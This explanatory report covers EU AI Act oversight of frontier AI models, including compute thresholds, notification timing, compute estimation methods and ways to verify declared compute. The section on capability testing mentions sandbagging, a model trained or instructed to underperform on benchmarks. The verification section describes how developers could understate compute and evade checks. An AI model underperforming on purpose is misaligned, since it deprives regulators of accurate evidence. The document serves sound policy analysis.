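# How the EU oversees frontier AI: training compute, model evaluations, incident reports and the start of an audit

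## Which bodies oversee frontier AI in the EU, and what do they watch?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers AI systems and the general-purpose AI models inside many of them. National authorities check most AI systems, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the models through its AI Office. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model and reports researchers' view that national supervision still dominates.

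People in the field use "frontier AI" for the most capable models of the day, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Act doesn't define the term. The nearest legal category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. To oversee models in that category, the Commission draws on three kinds of information: how much computing power went into a model, how it performs in tests, and what harm has followed from its use.

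### Models, systems and training runs

An AI model becomes an AI system when someone adds the other parts a product needs, such as a user interface. OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 are models, and a chatbot that runs on one of them is a system.

The AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model by its breadth. The model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for use in many different products. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but under the Commission's guidelines a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) on a large dataset takes about that much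 computation. The figure is only indicative, so the category may exclude a narrow model above it or include a versatile model below it.

A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a model takes vast numbers of these operations. The developer feeds data through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats. One stretch of this work is called a training run, and the total number of operations used to train the model is its training compute. The largest run, pre-training, usually comes first and gives the model its general abilities. Shorter rounds of post-training then shape it into an assistant or an agent.

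For legal purposes, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider sells the result under a new name. A supervisor therefore cannot count models by counting product launches, and the Commission acknowledges that establishing whether a release is a new model may require non-public technical details.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. They apply wherever the provider has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and OpenAI and Anthropic are both in scope. Purely internal use can also count as placing a model on the market, at least where the model is essential to a service for customers in the EU or affects the rights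 of people there. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of a model with systemic risk have more to do, including evaluating the model and assessing and reducing its risks. Systemic risk here means large-scale harm that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models. Help Net Security, in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, lists the kinds that the Commission has in mind:

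- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
- threats to fundamental rights

A model enters this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes such capabilities once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Evidence of good safeguards is generally not enough, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still presents a systemic risk, even if a reduced one.

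### Compute, evaluations and incidents

Training compute is useful to a regulator because it is available earlier than any other measure of a model. A processor that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 operations, while ten thousand of them working together would need less than twelve days. A developer has to plan and reserve that much capacity well ahead, so the Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before a large pre-training run starts.

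The threshold is best understood as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look, because compute is only a rough measure of danger. More operations allow a developer to train a larger model on more data, and capabilities have tended to rise with both. But the total doesn't show what the data contained, how efficient the training method was, or what the finished model will do when a user asks for help with a cyberattack. The lawmakers knew this, and in a recital of the Act, reproduced on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, they set the aim that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk and added individual designation to complement them. The right to contest the presumption covers models that used a lot of compute but turned out unremarkable.

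Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it can find and exploit a flaw in computer software, or whether it still refuses a dangerous request when the user disguises it. They provide much more direct evidence than an operation count. But they come later, since testers need a model to test, and cost more, since testers need access, computing power and rare skills. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as very thin. Evaluations can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but even a well-funded one can miss an ability that a different test would reveal.

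Incidents are the least disputable evidence, because something has already happened. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

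The definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, which fits awkwardly with rules for models. Incident reports also come too late for the people harmed by the first incident, but they help a supervisor anticipate the next one and judge whether the provider's earlier tests and risk estimates were any good.

So the evidence improves as the time left to prevent harm runs out. Waiting for certainty would mean acting only after the damage, but a supervisor that acted on compute alone would spend much of its effort on harmless models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from November 2026, in which the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such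 as those about compute use and evaluation results.

### The bodies and their roles

The **European Commission** has the legal power over model providers, and its AI Office does the oversight work. The Office has no separate legal existence, because the Act's definitions treat any mention of it as a mention of the Commission. The Office also writes guidelines and organises codes of practice.

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", the chapter on general-purpose AI models, and requires it to entrust the task to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). A national authority that runs into a problem with a model cannot proceed against the provider under that chapter, but it can ask the Commission to use its powers where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. By contrast, national authorities enforce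 EU data protection law and have to cooperate on cross-border cases. Christoph thinks central enforcement will spare the AI Act the fragmentation that has slowed data protection enforcement across 27 countries.

The **AI Board** has one representative from each member state, with the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor as observers. It advises and coordinates but cannot order providers to do anything. According to *EU AI Act*, a guide to the governance structure by the law firm CMS, the Board also gathers member states' opinions on warnings about general-purpose AI models and submits its findings to the Commission. At its tenth meeting, in November 2026, it endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for a two-year term.

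The **scientific panel** gives the Commission expertise it might otherwise lack. In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the European Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent members on 1 June 2026. They serve two-year terms and work on areas including systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods. The panel can also issue qualified alerts, so its role is not only advisory. National authorities can call on it too.

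The **Advisory Forum**, which the Commission appointed at the same time, has members from industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia. It advises on a broad range of questions, including technical standards. In November 2026 its members elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views.

**Market surveillance authorities** are the national bodies that check AI systems already on the market. They can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Each member state had to designate its authorities and a single point of contact for AI Act matters by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin found that the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026. An amendment in July 2026 slightly narrowed the authorities' remit by giving the AI Office oversight of certain AI systems, mainly those that a company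 builds on its own model.

The **European Data Protection Supervisor**, the EU's own privacy regulator, acts as the market surveillance authority for AI systems that EU institutions use. If a Commission department deployed a chatbot, the Supervisor would check it.

Two technical bodies support the others. The **Joint Research Centre** is the Commission's in-house science service. The Commission has said that one of the Centre's research projects, on what should count as a general-purpose AI model, contributes to the AI Office's guidance. **ENISA**, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, is a permanent member of the Advisory Forum, along with the EU's fundamental rights agency and the standardisation bodies. Neither body can enforce the duties of model providers.

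### When the rules apply

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The duties for high-risk AI systems follow a separate timetable. Those for systems in sensitive fields, such as employment and law enforcement, were also to start on 2 August 2026, and those for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the timetable for models. According to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of these duties was due to start.

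| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI systems in sensitive fields |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI systems in regulated products |

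The grace period for older models may also cover a product launched today if the original model reached the EU market before August 2025, because later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model. The Commission acknowledges this possibility in its published answers.

### From a question to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start with what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues", and the Commission reserves its formal powers for cases in which these are not sufficient. The formal process starts with Article 91, which lets the Commission demand documents and information. If the information is insufficient, or the scientific panel has issued a qualified alert about systemic risks, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, itself or through independent experts,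 and can require access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93 it can then require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, at the extreme, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101 it can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Christoph estimates that the 3% ceiling on fines would be more than 9 billion euros for a company of Alphabet's size. The Commission can fine a provider before the end of a case, because refusing a request for information is itself an offence. If a provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case without a fine, much as it does in competition cases.

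Signing the Code of Practice affects how much of this oversight a provider is likely to face. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta declined to sign. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories, and that other providers should expect more requests for information and more detailed ones.

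All these powers concern what a provider must document, test, report and correct. A provider does not need the Commission's approval to start training. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the compute threshold, but it does not have to wait for an answer. Compute permits, which developers would need before starting a run above a set size, are only a proposal. The Act also does not provide for anything called an audit of a training run. To get an outside examination of a particular run's size, safeguards, test results and incidents, the Commission would have to combine requests for information with evaluations.

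## When must a developer tell the Commission about a large training run?

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or within two weeks of knowing that it will. In a large run, the developer normally knows before the model passes the threshold, because developers calculate how much compute a run will use before reserving thousands of chips for months. How much warning the Commission gets therefore depends on when the developer legally counts as knowing.

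### Articles 51 and 52

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model above the compute threshold is at least as capable as the most advanced models, which is the main condition for systemic risk. A provider that disputes the presumption has to produce the evidence.

Article 52 sets out the procedure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies both articles. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but they don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

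A provider can attach to its notification an argument that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission expects the argument to include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model doesn't exist yet. It strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the tools the model will use. The argument must manifestly call into question the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so an argument for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should be more likely to succeed than one for a model at 4 × 10^25.

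Submitting the argument doesn't suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects it, the provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the underlying facts change substantially or turn out to be wrong.

The Commission can designate a model itself in two situations:

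- It concludes from the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include benchmark results and the model's reach, that the model belongs in the category. The duties then start when the provider learns of the decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, if it has new reasons.
- The provider should have notified and didn't. The duties then reach back to the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can also impose a fine.

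The Commission has been able to take these decisions since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. It expected providers already training or planning such a model on that date to notify it within two weeks.

### Two ways to measure a run

The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the maximum on the chip's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of it that the training achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

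The parameter-based method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula includes only the active parameters.

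For example, a developer might train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 20,000 chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second.

- By hardware: 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP
- By parameters: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The example is invented but realistic. An Nvidia H100 chip has roughly that peak speed, and Meta used 16,384 of them to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of almost the same size.

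The two results are about 15% apart, closer than the average gap of a factor of 1.4 that Erben and colleagues found when they compared both methods on 23 models. A gap of that average size makes no difference to a run at four times the threshold, but it can decide a borderline case. If the hardware method gives 1.2 × 10^25 and the parameter method gives 0.86 × 10^25, only the first figure would oblige the developer to notify the Commission. The Commission lets providers choose their method as long as they judge the estimate accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues propose requiring providers to report both figures and applying the threshold to the geometric mean. In this example the mean is 1.02 × 10^25, so the developer would have to notify.

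Chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. If the developer in the example switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and kept the same utilisation, it would reach the threshold in about half the time.

### The moment of knowing

The 20,000 chips together perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second, so the run crosses the threshold after about 14.5 days. If the two weeks for notifying the Commission started only then, they would end near day 29 of the 60-day run, when almost half the training would be done.

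With a larger cluster, the notice could come too late to be useful during training. xAI had 100,000 H100 chips running at one site by July 2024. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would cross the threshold on the third day and finish the whole 4.1 × 10^25 run in twelve days. A two-week notice period that began when the run crossed the threshold would end about five days after training finished.

The Act avoids this result by also starting the clock when the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold. But knowledge builds up gradually. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer might be said to know:

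| Point | Timing relative to training | What the developer has | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before | Design ideas, approximate size, maximum compute available | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data | Compute estimate still uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Method may still change |
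| Commitment of resources to pre-training | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Developer has already committed major resources |
| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | Exact total | Too late for prevention |

They choose the fourth point, the commitment of resources. By then the developer has finished its scaling experiments, small trial runs used to predict how a larger one will behave. It can therefore estimate the run's total compute with high confidence, but hasn't yet spent most of it. Notices at the first or second point would give the regulator months to prepare, but many would describe plans that the developer later changed.

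These timings are approximate because Erben and colleagues had little public information about how companies plan their runs and relied partly on informal conversations with employees. They also give different lead times, estimating in their summary that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins, but recommending a first notice three to four weeks before training.

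They would have the developer attach five kinds of evidence:

- the computing capacity allocated to each phase of training, including the number and type of chips
- the expected efficiency, including utilisation and number format
- the method used to estimate the compute, with its assumptions about architecture, data and hardware failures
- the shortest and longest planned duration
- a timeline with milestones and an expected completion date

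A regulator could use this material to repeat both calculations, though it would still have to trust the inputs. Erben and colleagues also want a more detailed submission when training ends and another when the model is final.

The European Commission asks for much less. The notification should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. For the run in the example, that could be "4.1 × 10^25 FLOP" and a paragraph about chips and utilisation. The guidelines don't mention a completion date, although the AI Office would need one to plan an evaluation. If its preparations took four weeks, as in a hypothetical case from Erben and colleagues, it would need at least four weeks' notice before the model was complete.

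The Commission tells providers to estimate their cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts and, if the estimate is above the threshold, to notify it without delay and within two weeks at most. A provider therefore can't wait until the run crosses the threshold, but its notice could still arrive after training starts. A provider that made its estimate the day before the run could notify on day 13 and argue that it had met the deadline. By then, the chips in the example would have done about 9 × 10^24 operations, just short of the threshold.

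The Commission is stricter in another respect than Erben and colleagues, whose test is reasonable certainty that the model will exceed the threshold. Under the guidelines, a provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to exceed it. A company that books 20,000 chips in spring for a two-month run in autumn arguably meets that test when it signs the contract, months before the commitment stage in the table. The guidelines don't specify how firm a plan has to be, so a provider that wants to avoid a dispute has good reason to notify early.

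But early notice makes it harder to contest the presumption. The provider can present its arguments with the notification, when it may not yet have a model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest comparisons with existing models instead, and the Commission accepts forecasts. A provider that expects an unremarkable model therefore has to argue from predictions, and must notify the Commission again if the model turns out substantially better than predicted.

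### What goes into the total

The Act refers to the cumulative compute used in training, including work before and after the main run. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Pre-training and fine-tuning count, as does generating synthetic data (training material that an AI model produces), unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100.

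Providers can leave out safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments whose results they discard, and the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one. The experiments are excluded on the grounds that they improve the model only through what people learn from them.

A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring, because the model can cross it late in training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. If another developer used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and the same share of its total for post-training, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would cross the threshold during post-training, long after the main run.

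Erben and colleagues would count some operations differently. They include an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They would therefore leave out the generation of synthetic data that another developer could reuse, although they acknowledge that a recital of the Act lists synthetic data generation as an activity that counts.

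The two approaches also differ when a developer builds a model by combining existing ones. Erben and colleagues give the example of ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined into a larger model. They would count only the largest component's compute, for a total of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission wants providers to include the compute used to produce all the weights they combine, which on a plain reading gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could exploit their rule by hiding compute in many slightly smaller components, but they had seen no evidence of this.

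### Does compute still track capability?

The presumption in Article 51 makes sense only if more compute generally means a more capable model. There is good evidence that this holds for pre-training. Across 231 language models in a dataset that Erben and colleagues reproduce, those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting text. Compute also helps predict a model's average score across many tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. That is a weakness for a law about systemic risk, because some of the dangers it addresses, such as cyberattacks, depend on particular skills.

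Developers can also improve those skills after pre-training with little extra compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, specialised fine-tuning raised a small model's accuracy on a set of mathematical problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. An improvement of this kind would barely increase the operation count. Pre-training compute is still a sign of general ability, because small models seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across different fields.

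**Reasoning at run time** is a larger problem for the threshold. Models such as OpenAI's o1 spend extra computation on each answer, for example by working through intermediate steps, which can improve performance without further training. None of this computation counts towards the total, although computation spent on the same techniques during training does. Erben and colleagues argue that such techniques fall outside a threshold for model developers because companies further down the supply chain would adopt them. This is not convincing for o1, since OpenAI itself built the extended reasoning into the product.

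**Synthetic data** makes the total harder to calculate. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission to the Commission's 2025 consultation, industry representatives asked it to exclude the compute used to generate this data. They argued that usually only some of the data ends up in the final training set, and that developers can't isolate the compute behind that part. The Commission decided to count discarded samples too, so developers don't have to trace which samples they kept, but they still need records of what they generated and for which model.

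A count that leaves out all synthetic data could miss most of the computation. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, needed about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves depended on the program's current state. A language model trained in a similar way could stay far below the threshold if the law counted only the operations used to train on the data.

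**Continuous training** affects the timing of notification more than the compute total. If a developer keeps updating a model, there is no single run to estimate in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer should notify the Commission when it commits to a training programme it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. Later versions from the same provider count as the same model, so the total can only rise. A series of small updates could eventually take the model over the threshold, even if none of them made it much more capable.

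In Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, the technology lawyer Wouter Seinen objected that a threshold in FLOP isn't technology-neutral. He said technology neutrality had until now been the gold standard for European technology law. He also doubted that the compute behind a model indicates its importance or risk. The Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

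### The case for testing capabilities instead

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper by industry representatives, argues that direct evaluation of capabilities is the best measure. It says a compute threshold catches too many ordinary models and misses large gains that developers achieve with little compute. The paper still accepts the threshold for now, because benchmarks become obsolete quickly as models approach the maximum score and there are no standard evaluation methods. It calls for a capability test as an optional alternative.

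Their proposals for modified models suggest how such a test might work. They list six categories of ability, including scientific reasoning, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. A modified model would pass if it did no better than the original in most of the relevant categories. This would avoid relying too heavily on any one benchmark, but a model could still pass after becoming much better at autonomous work and software engineering, both relevant to cyberattacks, if it had not improved in the other four categories.

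Erben and colleagues see several problems with benchmark thresholds. Scores change with the wording of a question, most benchmarks cover narrow fields, and a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out an ability. A developer could also train or instruct a model to underperform (known as sandbagging), and would have an incentive to do so if a low score reduced its legal duties. A developer can reduce its training compute too, but this usually makes the model weaker. Erben and colleagues think a varied set of benchmarks and standardised test procedures would help with some of these problems.

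Their most important objection is that the Commission can't use tests, however good they become, to learn about a training run before it starts. This is a strong argument for keeping compute as the trigger for notification, but a much weaker one for letting compute determine which duties apply to a finished model. The Act already allows capability evidence at that stage, when a provider contests the presumption or the Commission designates a model.

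Erben and colleagues would use the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and leave the Commission to designate any others that present a systemic risk, including small but capable ones. The Commission would have to find out about those models without a notification from the provider.

### Is the threshold changing?

A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as their training compute grows. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it would grow 64- to 125-fold in three years. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that training at 10^25 FLOP costs only about $7 million, which many companies nowhere near the frontier can afford.

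They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, and industry asks for the same figure in its submission. The 60-day run in the example would then need no notification, and the same 20,000 chips would take about 145 days to reach the new threshold. Erben and colleagues are mainly concerned about the AI Office's capacity. Their forecasts for three dates up to August 2026 put the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at anywhere from 25 to about 2,000, a range too wide to be much use for planning the office's staffing.

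More efficient training methods are a reason not to raise the threshold. If developers can reach the same capability with less compute each year, a growing number of capable models will fall below a fixed threshold, and even more would fall below a higher one. Raising the threshold therefore makes sense only if the aim is to follow the frontier. The Commission would have to lower it to catch every model above a given level of danger.

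The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. The law provides no formula for automatic adjustment (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way to rebut the presumption.

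A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission follows that order, it could raise the threshold before it has clearer criteria for designating capable models below it.

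Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. A change would need careful timing, because training takes months and a developer may plan a run under one threshold and finish it under another. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds so that developers can plan their runs accordingly.

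## Can the declared compute be checked, and can undeclared runs be found?

A developer could avoid the duties for models with systemic risk by declaring too little compute or by not declaring a training run at all. The Commission can ask for the records behind a declared figure, but if a run is undeclared, it first has to discover that the run took place. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

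Erben and colleagues describe the methods a regulator could use but don't recommend a particular combination. The easiest methods use paperwork that providers already have to keep, while the most reliable need technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Comparing estimates of a declared run

The easiest check is to calculate total compute in several ways and see whether the results match. The provider has all the inputs for the hardware-based and parameter-based methods. The AI Act also requires it to document each model's computing resources, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, and the Commission can request that documentation.

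Energy consumption makes a third estimate possible. Take again the invented run of 20,000 chips for 60 days, which comes to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking, the run uses 28.8 million kilowatt-hours. A regulator that knew only the energy total could work backwards:

- 28.8 million kWh ÷ 1 kW per chip = 28.8 million chip-hours
- 28.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

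The result is only as accurate as the assumptions about power draw and utilisation. Erben and colleagues add that the energy data would have to be detailed enough to isolate the training. An electricity bill for a whole site wouldn't be detailed enough, because it covers many customers running many kinds of work.

Honest estimates don't match exactly either. According to Erben and colleagues, hardware-based and parameter-based figures for the same model can differ by up to a factor of two. They would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. A false declaration can easily fall between those two figures. Suppose the developer's documents put the 60-day run at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP:

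(4.1 × 10^25) ÷ (0.9 × 10^25) ≈ 4.6

The declared figure is below the compute threshold, so the developer would avoid the extra duties unless the Commission designated the model. A test that catches only tenfold discrepancies would miss this understatement, which is by a factor of 4.6. It would also miss a run of almost 10^26 FLOP declared as just under 10^25.

A tenfold gap is therefore a reasonable standard for proof, but it is too high a threshold for deciding when to ask questions. A 4.6-fold gap is already more than twice the largest that Erben and colleagues expect from honest estimates. They suggest that the regulator ask for a more detailed justification of each estimate, including its inputs.

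The number of chips and the training time can reveal more than the declared total alone. At peak speed, 20,000 chips could perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 60 days. A declared total of 0.9 × 10^25 would be only about 9% of that capacity, while 20% to 60% is typical for language models. Problems during training could explain the low figure, but the developer should then have engineering records of them.

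A provider may also have an innocent reason for declaring much less compute than a cluster performed, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude safety tests and failed experiments from the total. Utilisation readings may not show whether this explains the gap, because they can't separate several jobs running on the same chip. Simplifications in the parameter formula explain very little of it. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. The Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties when they make an estimate, and it can reasonably give less weight to an explanation that a provider offers only after being asked.

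The main weakness of these comparisons is that the provider supplies almost every input, so false figures will pass if they are consistent with each other. Erben and colleagues accept that cross-checking can't detect this kind of fraud, and that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware. Even with access, there would be a lot to inspect. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. They suggest accepting averages for the whole cluster instead of logs for every chip.

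### Records held by cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. To bill customers and monitor performance, these companies already record which chips a customer used, for how long, how the chips were networked and how much power they drew. Ansari rates such records as usable for oversight today.

The hardware configuration shows roughly what kind of work a customer was doing. A customer that used tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks was probably training a large model. The chip-hours give an upper limit on the size of the run, since the customer may have spent some of the time on other work. A bill for 28.8 million chip-hours would confirm the hardware side of the example without relying on the developer's account. It wouldn't show the number of parameters or training tokens, which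 developers tend to guard more closely than their hardware use.

Software can distinguish between kinds of work more precisely. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. But when training runs are rare, most of the jobs such a classifier flags could be false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and it misjudged 5% of each group, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Restricting it to the largest jobs would remove most false alarms. Like the other methods here, classifiers work best when developers cooperate, and a determined developer might evade them.

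Cloud records are also less independent when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as with Google. They don't cover developers that own their chips.

Location is a bigger obstacle. Erben and colleagues state that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, but the work they cite seems to be about computing efficiency, so the figure may be unreliable. The AI Act's duties for model providers don't apply to a company in Texas just because it rents chips to a provider. To demand that company's records, the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or reach an agreement with the United States.

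Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that providers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the relevant records and submit them as proof, though the cloud companies could refuse. This would mostly help an honest provider whose estimate is just below the threshold. A dishonest provider wouldn't ask, but its lack of records would stand out if most of its competitors submitted theirs.

### Looking for undeclared runs

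To find undeclared runs, the Commission has to start with the organisations that have enough computing power for a large run and compare them with the models that people in the EU can use. It doesn't need to find every large run in the world, because the Act's duties generally apply to models on the EU market.

**Customer identification** would require cloud companies to establish who rents large amounts of compute, as banks must identify their customers under anti-money-laundering rules. The records could include the customer's corporate structure, its real owners and the purpose of the work. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim in which the cloud company counts each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and sets warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. With the chips in the example, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours,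 so a warning at half that threshold would come after about 3.5 million.

The United States ordered a basic version of this for foreign customers in October 2023 and revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari expects customer identification to need some engineering but no new research, and sees coordination between cloud companies as the main difficulty. The method would show who had the means to train a large model, but not what they trained. In the EU, it would face the same jurisdiction problem as other cloud records.

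**A register of large clusters** could also cover companies that own their chips. A regulator could build one from public announcements, such as Meta's about its purchase of 350,000 H100 chips, and from mandatory disclosures by cluster owners and chip sellers. The American order required companies to report clusters with a peak capacity above 10^20 operations per second, which is about the capacity of 100,000 H100s.

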